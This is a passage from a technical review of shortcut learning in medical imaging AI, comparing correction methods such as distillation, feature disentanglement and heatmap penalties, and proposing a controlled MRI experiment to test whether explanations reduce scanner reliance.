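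For the balanced slides, clustering failed to give the team the labels they needed for the healthy images. A few of these images had a black bar across part of the picture, and they stood out more than the ones from the unusual hospital. The bar appeared only in healthy tissue in this sample, so the clustering had found another possible shortcut that nobody was looking for, though the team did not test whether the classifier relied on it. The result is encouraging for clustering as a way to discover problems.

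On the one-sided slides, the labels were correct for 71 and 65 percent of the images in the two healthy clusters, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. On the follicles, they were correct for 63 to 97 percent, depending on the cluster. The table shows how the average group accuracy changed when these labels replaced the correct ones.

| Correction | Slides, one-sided shortcut | Follicles |
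|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 81.8% → 77.5% | 82.7% → 76.1% |
| Worst-group training | 81.0% → 77.0% | 79.2% → 73.5% |
| Projection | 81.5% → 76.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% → 75.8% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

With cluster labels, the gradient penalty made the follicle classifier perform worse than it did without correction. On the slides, worst-group training with cluster labels still raised the average score slightly, but the worst group's score was 38.6 percent, compared with 75.6 percent with correct labels and 42.1 percent without correction. This was because the training had partly emphasized the wrong groups.

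The team also knew what the clusters were supposed to show, and doubts that someone without this knowledge could have found the same settings. The results are therefore probably better than a hospital could expect when searching for an unknown shortcut. Clustering is often unnecessary when the shortcut is known. For example, Camelyon17 records the hospital for every slide, and a program can measure a follicle's size.

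Distillation needs no such labels, so its results stay at 75.4 percent on the one-sided slides and 83.9 percent on the follicles, where its lead over the next best method grows to 5.6 points. This wider lead is a better argument for distillation than its narrow lead with correct labels, although distillation still depends on a teacher that gives the right answers.

### Separating disease and shortcut inside the network

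Corrections without explanations can do much better with more data than they did on 1,000 slides. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a February 2026 benchmark, Müller and Berens tested several of them on two tasks. The first was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The second was detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans, where they added the shortcut with a filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail throughout the image. In both tasks, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95 percent of the training images.

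The simplest correction, rebalancing, repeats images from the rare groups until all groups are equally common. Feature disentanglement instead divides the network's internal representation into a part z₁ that predicts the disease and a part z₂ that predicts the shortcut. Each part had only two numbers here. The training objective is

total loss = classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where the classification loss covers both predictions and D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only when the parts are statistically independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information. Adversarial training, a third approach, uses one shared representation and adjusts it until a second classifier can no longer read the shortcut from it.

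The table gives the AUC on test images where the link was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the shortcut from the representation used for the disease (50 percent is chance).

| Training | Chest X-rays: AUC | Sex still readable | Eye scans: AUC | Filter still readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
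| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone performed almost as well as the best method and took two minutes to train. Adding distance correlation made sex much harder to predict from the network's representation but raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. This fits Achara and colleagues' earlier finding that a network can contain information about sex without it affecting diagnoses much. On the eye scans, combining rebalancing with distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 compared with rebalancing alone. Mutual information worked about as well but took 76 minutes to train, compared with 10 for the combination.

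These results suggest that a shortage of images in the rare groups, more than the lack of an explanation, limited the methods without explanations in Delzer and Bender's study. The X-ray task drew on a collection of about 100,000 training images, so its rare groups presumably had far more than eight images. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that last-layer retraining and worst-group training had worked well elsewhere with hundreds of images in the rare groups.

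The shortcut in the eye scans has no location that a mask could cover. The combined method still came within 0.01 of the AUC of 0.99 it achieved on scans without the filter. However, it used a shortcut label for every training image, and Müller and Berens tested only one known shortcut at a time. They warn that a network may start using another spurious feature once a correction has removed the first.

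### Learning from a specialist teacher

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, also use an unbiased teacher, but without counterfactuals or any other explanation. They train the teacher on a clean fifth of the images. The student learns from the remaining four fifths, to which they add a shortcut. Small classifiers attached to the layers of both networks estimate the diagnosis at each stage, and the student has to match the teacher's estimates as well as the correct labels:

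total loss = classification loss + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and the teacher's predicted probabilities at layer i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. The method works at every layer because different shortcuts appear at different depths. The biased network was overconfident from its earliest layers when the team added faint noise to the whole image, but only in later layers when the team added a small square.

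They measured reliance as the gap in sensitivity (the share of sick patients the network recognises) between images where the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis and images where it contradicts it. The table gives this gap for networks trained on images in which the shortcut and the diagnosis agreed 95 percent of the time. The tasks were to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays and malignant skin lesions. CutMix is a general technique that swaps patches between training images.

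| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.959 | 0.861 |
| Worst-group training | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.800 |
| CutMix | 0.975 | 0.325 | 0.922 | 0.311 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.372 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| Ordinary, no shortcut in training | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.409 | 0.056 |

The specialist teacher greatly reduced the gap in every case. However, the gap does not measure reliance alone. The skin network in the last row had never learned to use the noise but still had a gap of 0.409, presumably because the noise obscures the lesion.

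The setup of this comparison gives the new method an advantage, much as the setup of the comparison with counterfactual distillation did. Boland and colleagues used none of the clean images in worst-group training, and they ran it with its published settings instead of tuning it. They also did not test the simplest use of the clean fifth of the data, which is to fine-tune an ordinary biased network on it.

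Their comparisons between versions of their method are more informative. When every sick patient's X-ray contained the fixed square, the gap was 0.662 if the student matched the teacher only at the final output, and 0.079 if it also matched the teacher at five intermediate layers. A version with no teacher, which only discouraged confident predictions in the intermediate layers, had a gap nearly as small, at 0.109, but its AUC was 0.677 instead of 0.747. The clean images may therefore have mattered less for suppressing the shortcut than for teaching the network what a collapsed lung looks like.

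The team also tried the method on synthetic 3D brain MRIs, where the shortcut was a subtle distortion of the brain's shape that matched the diagnosis in 65 percent of cases. The validation images had the same bias, as they would in most hospitals. The specialist teacher reduced the gap significantly, though not to the level of a network trained without the distortion.

A teacher trained on only 56 skin images still reduced the gap considerably. For the simplest shortcuts, keeping artefacts out of the teacher's data mattered more than the number of images. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in 5 percent of the teacher's X-rays of sick patients, the student was already noticeably worse, whereas a square in a random position did little harm even at 15 percent. Whoever selects the teacher's images therefore has to know about the most obvious artefacts and remove them. Counterfactual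 distillation may have the same weakness, but in the medical experiments its teachers learned from data the researchers had already balanced.

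## An MRI experiment that would show an explanation changed the model

To show that an explanation made an MRI classifier rely less on the scanner, researchers would have to measure that reliance before and after the correction and rule out other causes of the change. Most studies instead report better heatmaps or higher accuracy, but both can occur even if the classifier relies on the scanner as much as before.

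### Heatmaps that change when the model hardly does

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, set out to give networks misleading heatmaps. They took three standard networks for everyday photographs and trained them further with

total loss = classification loss + λ × heatmap loss.

In one version, the heatmap loss was the squared difference between the network's heatmap and a mask that marked an arbitrary region, such as the picture's frame, as important. In another, the loss was the relevance on the pixels that ranked highest in the original heatmap, so training reduced that relevance. With Grad-CAM, the second version altered the heatmap, by the team's criterion, on at least 96 percent of 10,000 photographs. The networks' accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.4 points.

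The team then checked whether one of these networks had started to use different parts of the image. When they disturbed pixels in the original heatmap's order, the predictions of the original and altered networks worsened almost identically. Disturbing pixels in the new heatmap's order harmed predictions less than disturbing them at random. The altered network therefore seems to have used much the same evidence as before, although a check based on averages can't prove that nothing changed.

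Explanation-guided training in medicine has the same kind of objective. The medical teams want a heatmap that reflects how the model makes its decisions, but the formula doesn't enforce this. Training can lower the heatmap term by changing the gradients used to compute the heatmap without changing the decisions. Checking with a second heatmap method is only a partial safeguard, because training DenseNet-121 against the LRP heatmap also altered the Grad-CAM heatmap for 62 percent of the photographs.

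*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a similar problem with tabular data. It repeats an attack in which a model keeps using a protected attribute, such as race, while its explanations point to harmless features. The altered models make predictions similar to the original's. The study also offers a check on explanations that always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones in this test, so this kind of manipulation may be detectable.

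Heatmaps can mislead without anyone intending it. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six kinds of explanation-guided training, partly on the ISIC skin images with coloured patches. A penalty on Grad-CAM reduced their score for heatmap relevance on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9 percent, but accuracy stayed at 88.4 percent. They count the cleaner heatmaps as an improvement, but the figures would be the same if the network still used the patches and the heatmap just no longer showed them. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) likewise reports better-placed heatmaps and comparable accuracy for fluid around the lungs.

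### Accuracy that rises with the wrong guidance

Higher accuracy on a shifted test set is better evidence, because it measures the model's predictions. But the guidance may have improved them for a reason unrelated to its content. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, showed this with networks that answer questions about pictures. In their benchmark, the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test, so a network that guesses from the question's wording does badly. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the network to be more sensitive to the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. The team repeated the training for both methods with irrelevant and random regions. The table gives test accuracy.

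| Regions the network learned to favour | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Wrong guidance worked as well as correct guidance. Shrestha and colleagues argue that any such penalty interferes with memorising the usual answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 percent to between 69.6 and 75.9 percent. A penalty that used no regions, and only pushed every answer's score towards zero on 1 percent of the training data, reached 48.9 percent.

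Reich and Schultz (2024) object in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the image features these networks receive often lack the information that the guidance points to. When they corrected this, guidance could be much more effective. The earlier result still shows that a gain of eight or nine points can be misleading without a control that uses wrong guidance, but it doesn't prove that guidance is useless.

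No medical study appears to have published a comparison of correct, wrong and no guidance on a test in which the shortcut fails. Friedrich and colleagues came closest, but they tested wrong guidance only on toy images, which were handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with a corner square that revealed the label during training. On the digits, the Right for the Right Reasons penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 points with arbitrary ones. Another penalty, CDEP, raised it by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones. A test with only correct masks would have missed this difference between the two methods.

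Two chest X-ray studies suggest that the content of guidance can matter in medicine. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, trained networks on 1,988 X-rays to detect any abnormality. DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.734 without guidance, 0.739 when lung outlines drawn by a program guided its heatmaps, and 0.762 when records of where radiologists had looked guided them. The three conditions ranked in the same order for two other networks. However, the lung outlines were coarse rather than wrong, and the test did not isolate a shortcut. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (2022) provides evidence only about heatmaps. Their placement improved when the radiologists' gaze was matched to the particular finding, but without that match it was no better than in a network trained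 without location data.

### Scanning the same people on several machines

The cleanest way to vary the scanner is to scan the same people on several machines. Researchers call these volunteers travelling subjects or travelling heads. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* distinguishes measurement bias, where machines record the same brain differently, from sampling bias, where sites recruit different people. Its team scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites, in 411 sessions. Because every site scanned the same men, the differences between sites contained no sampling bias.

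In *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 healthy adults, each on six of eight machines from the three main makers. Nine of the volunteers also had five repeat scans on one machine. Two scans of one person differ slightly even on the same machine, and only variation beyond that level is due to the change of machine. For some groups of brain measurements, one person's values varied as much between machines as different people's values did on a single machine.

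This design can also measure how much a trained network depends on the scanner. *Predicting brain age with deep learning from raw imaging data* (2016) tested a network that estimates a person's age from an unprocessed scan. Agreement between repeated estimates, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on the same machine but 0.66 between a Siemens and a Philips machine. Only 11 people were scanned on both, so the second figure has a wide confidence interval, from 0.17 to 0.89.

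Existing collections are poorly suited to testing a dementia classifier. Warrington and colleagues' volunteers had a mean age of 31.5 and no neurological illness. A reasonable classifier would call nearly all of them healthy on any machine, so few diagnoses would change even if the scanner shifted every score. The team also removed faces from the published scans for privacy, so these scans differ from the whole-head scans some classifiers use. According to *Machine Learning for Brain MRI Data Harmonisation*, most such datasets have no more than 20 people, and long gaps between scans are a common weakness. *Traveling Subject-Informed Harmonization Increases Reliability of Brain Diffusion Tensor and Neurite Mapping* describes a larger project with 75 people and 13 sites.

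Comparing a person's heatmaps between visits would be a poor substitute for comparing predictions, because explanations can change even when the model does not. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) examined the explanations of a fixed model that predicts cognitive test scores. Explanations from two halves of one session had an average correlation of 0.95, but those from separate visits averaged only about 0.61.

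### Editing the image

With image editing, volunteers don't need to travel. *RoentMod* (September 2025) describes a program that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", and is designed to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Two readers judged 93 percent of 800 edited images realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89 to 99 percent of the images meant to show them. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they appeared in only 76 and 70 percent.

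The team then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and tested four published networks on the edited images. All four also raised their scores for findings the team had not meant to add. Even in the network least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the other findings' scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. Training a new network on both real and edited images largely corrected the problem. Compared with a network trained only on real NIH images, its AUC was 3 to 19 percent higher in internal tests and 1 to 11 percent higher for five of six findings in external tests.

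The edits were less precise than the experiment needs. For most other findings, an unintended enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 percent of the images, so some of the networks' responses may have been correct. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which may have made their verdict too favourable. Because each edited image added only one finding, the retrained network also learned a slight reverse shortcut, tending to underpredict a finding when another was present. The gain in AUC also includes the effect of adding 136,000 synthetic images from a generator trained on a different hospital's X-rays.

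For MRI, the program would have to make a scan from one machine look as if it came from another. *Enhancing magnetic resonance imaging-driven Alzheimer's disease classification performance using generative adversarial learning* does something similar for magnet strength, using a generator to improve the quality of scans from weaker, 1.5-tesla machines. But if most of the dementia patients in the generator's training data were scanned on one machine, the generator might add atrophy along with that machine's noise, much as RoentMod adds enlarged hearts. Researchers could check this by comparing the edited scans with real scans of travelling subjects.

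### Varying how strongly the network encodes the scanner

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, leave the images alone and vary the network. Their example is a classifier for fluid around the lungs that might use the patient's age as a shortcut:

1. They train a network with two outputs, the diagnosis and the patient's age, which share all but the last stage.
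2. They multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age.
3. They freeze the shared layers and train a simple predictor of age on them. Its error shows how much information about age remains.
4. They measure how much the classifier's error rates vary with the patient's age.
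5. They repeat this with 25 factors and five random starting points, which gives 125 networks, and test whether those that encode age more strongly also treat ages more unequally.

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding. The correlation was −0.22 on the original data and −0.67 when the team skewed the training data so that patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than the others. It was not significant on balanced data. As Achara and colleagues also found, the amount of encoded information did not reliably indicate a shortcut by itself. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by about 47 percent per decade of age after skewed training and by 1.6 percent after balanced training.

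The test is less conclusive when the effect is weak. In a classifier of skin conditions, the correlation for acne was −0.18 and not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not explain the unequal performance. But that figure is close to the −0.22 they count as a shortcut in the X-rays. They also note that the test detects a shortcut without measuring its size. Because the test examines a family of specially trained networks, its results apply more to the data and training method than to the particular network a hospital uses.

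In the MRI experiment, the second output would predict the scanner, and the fourth step would measure how often a person's diagnosis changes between scanners. This would be a useful preliminary test of whether the training data create a scanner shortcut.

### The design

Suppose a group of hospitals has a large pool of scans in which two machines, A and B, each examined both dementia patients and healthy people. The researchers select 2,000 scans for training, matched for age and sex:

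| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy | 100 | 900 |

A network that recognises only the scanner would classify 90 percent of these people correctly. Assembling the pool would be difficult. Kushol and colleagues had access to ADNI and still describe finding enough scans from all three main scanner makers as the primary challenge of their study.

The researchers first train ten ordinary networks from different random starting points. They then copy each network and continue its training in five ways, so every correction starts from the same ten networks. Friedrich and colleagues found that four of their six methods could still correct a network after 50 rounds of ordinary training on toy images. The arms are:

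| Arm | Further training | Mask | Heatmap penalty | Scanner labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | None | No | No |
| Equal extra training | Yes | None | No | No |
| Penalty, correct masks | Yes | Correct | Yes | No |
| Penalty, wrong masks | Yes | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Masked images | Yes | Correct | No | No |
| Rebalanced data | Yes | None | No | Yes |

The correct masks cover the hippocampi, the surrounding parts of the temporal lobes and the ventricles. The wrong masks have the same shapes and sizes but lie elsewhere in the head. Another patient's mask would not work as a wrong mask, because the hippocampus is in nearly the same place in everyone. Both penalty arms use the same λ. If the researchers tuned λ separately for each arm, they might choose a negligible penalty for the wrong masks, and that arm would in effect become a second extra-training arm.

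The masked-image arm shuffles the voxels outside the correct mask. Shuffling did at least as well as a heatmap penalty in the hospital-shortcut test on chest X-rays. The rebalanced arm repeats scans from the two small groups. All arms train for the same number of steps and use the same validation scans, drawn equally from the four groups.

For the main outcome, 100 people with mild dementia and 100 healthy people of similar age have two scans on each machine within a few weeks. None of them appears in the training data. The measure is

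scanner effect = share of diagnoses that differ between A and B − share that differ between two scans on the same machine.

Suppose the diagnosis changes for 24 percent of people in one arm and 12 percent in another. With 200 people, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if we treat the arms as independent samples, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 people, as in Warrington and colleagues' collection, the standard error would be about 12 points, as large as the difference itself.

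A network that classifies everyone as healthy has a scanner effect of zero, so the second outcome measures whether the network still detects dementia. This outcome is the AUC on scans of dementia patients and healthy people from a third scanner, C, which contributed no training data.

The experiment needs the ten starting points because results vary between training runs. For a causal claim, repeating runs is a better use of computing time than running 44 combinations of network and penalty strength once each, as Faruqui and Dubey did.

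### What different results would mean

The figures in this part are invented. Suppose ordinary training gives a scanner effect of 30 percent and an AUC of 0.74 on machine C, extra training gives 29 percent and 0.74, and rebalancing gives 8 percent and 0.84. The table shows five possible outcomes for the other three arms, with the scanner effect first and the AUC second.

| Invented outcome | Penalty, correct masks | Penalty, wrong masks | Masked images |
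|---|---|---|---|
| The heatmap penalty helps | 10%, 0.83 | 28%, 0.73 | 20%, 0.78 |
| Any penalty helps | 12%, 0.80 | 13%, 0.80 | 21%, 0.78 |
| The mask is enough | 11%, 0.82 | 28%, 0.73 | 10%, 0.82 |
| Only accuracy improves | 29%, 0.80 | 30%, 0.74 | 29%, 0.75 |
| Only the heatmap improves | 29%, 0.74 | 30%, 0.73 | 28%, 0.74 |

In this example, the causal claim for the heatmap penalty is well supported, because reliance fell by 20 points with the correct masks but hardly changed with the wrong ones, and shuffling the voxels outside the correct masks achieved only half as much. Another way of using the masks, such as the worst-case image changes that Heo, Piratla and colleagues tested on skin images, might match the penalty. Rebalancing did slightly better than the penalty, so a hospital that knows which machine made each scan would have no reason to prefer the penalty.

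If any penalty reduces reliance on the spurious feature, the result matches Shrestha and colleagues' finding that training reduced reliance regardless of where the relevance was located. The penalty may have made the network less sensitive to all fine detail, including scanner noise. If the mask alone is enough, the outlines caused the reduction, not the heatmap.

In the fourth outcome, the penalty would have improved the model's recognition of atrophy without reducing its reliance on the shortcut. The AUC on the new machine would rise from 0.74 to 0.80, but 29 percent of people would still get a different diagnosis on a different scanner. If a study reported only accuracy, readers would mistake this outcome for a success.

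For a scanner signature, the last outcome or a small version of the first seems most likely, because the signature is also present inside the mask. To check this, the researchers could take a person's scan from machine A and replace everything outside the mask with the same region from that person's scan on machine B. Joining two scans can leave a visible seam, so as a control they would make the same replacement using the person's second scan on A. If the penalised network's diagnosis stays the same with the surroundings from B but changes when the whole scan comes from B, the penalty worked outside the mask and the network still relies on the signature inside it.

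### A marker in the corner of the image

The experiment is much easier if the suspected feature is a marker, such as a letter or tag, in the corner of the scan. A program can add the marker to any scan or paint it out, so nobody has to travel. In training, 90 percent of the dementia patients' scans and 10 percent of the healthy people's scans carry the marker. The main outcome is the share of test scans whose diagnosis changes when the program adds or removes it. Repeat scans are unnecessary because a fixed network normally gives the same answer to the same image. The control is instead a meaningless patch of the same size and brightness, which shows how much of the effect comes from altering the corner at all.

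The wrong masks can also be more exact. The correct mask penalises relevance in the corner with the marker, and the wrong mask penalises it in an equally large area of the opposite corner, so the two arms differ only in whether the mask covers the marker. The masked-image arm shuffles the marked corner. For the second outcome, the researchers use scans from a new hospital and add the marker to half of the scans in each diagnostic group.

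A heatmap penalty has a better chance here than with a scanner signature, because the marker lies entirely outside the brain. It will still have difficulty doing better than masking the corner, which removes the marker completely. Success with the marker wouldn't show that the method works on a scanner signature. If only one machine prints the marker, a network that stops using it may rely on that machine's noise instead, so the researchers should measure the scanner effect as well.

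### When an explanation only prompts a person to act

In many audits, the heatmap only prompts someone to change the data or the network. For example, after Friedrich and colleagues penalised relevance on the coloured patches in the skin images, the heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which the team had not considered a possible shortcut. They describe a cycle in which the program selects images and shows its predictions with explanations, a person returns corrections, and the network trains on them. Their experiments don't show what people would notice or do, because they used ready-made masks instead of a person's corrections.

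To test this route, researchers would randomise teams of people instead of networks. Sixty teams, each with a radiologist and a programmer, could receive the same biased dementia classifier, its training scans and a spreadsheet of diagnoses and scanners. Twenty teams also get the classifier's heatmaps. Another twenty get heatmaps from a network trained on balanced data, but aren't told that the heatmaps come from a different network. The remaining twenty get no heatmaps. Every team has the same time and computing power, and nobody draws their attention to the scanner. The teams may crop the scans, rebalance the data, retrain the classifier or leave it as it is, and each submits a final version.

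The outcomes are again the scanner effect in the travelling subjects and the AUC on machine C. If teams with the real heatmaps produce classifiers that depend less on the scanner than those from both other groups, the explanations caused the change by influencing the people who saw them. If teams with the other network's heatmaps do equally well, the heatmaps may only have encouraged people to look for problems. If teams without heatmaps do equally well, the spreadsheet was probably enough, since it shows that 90 percent of the patients came from one machine.

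Each team should also receive a second classifier that does not rely on the scanner, and should not be told which is which. Because heatmaps often highlight features that a network ignores, some teams will probably try to correct this second classifier too. Any loss of AUC from those corrections is one of the harms of using heatmaps this way.
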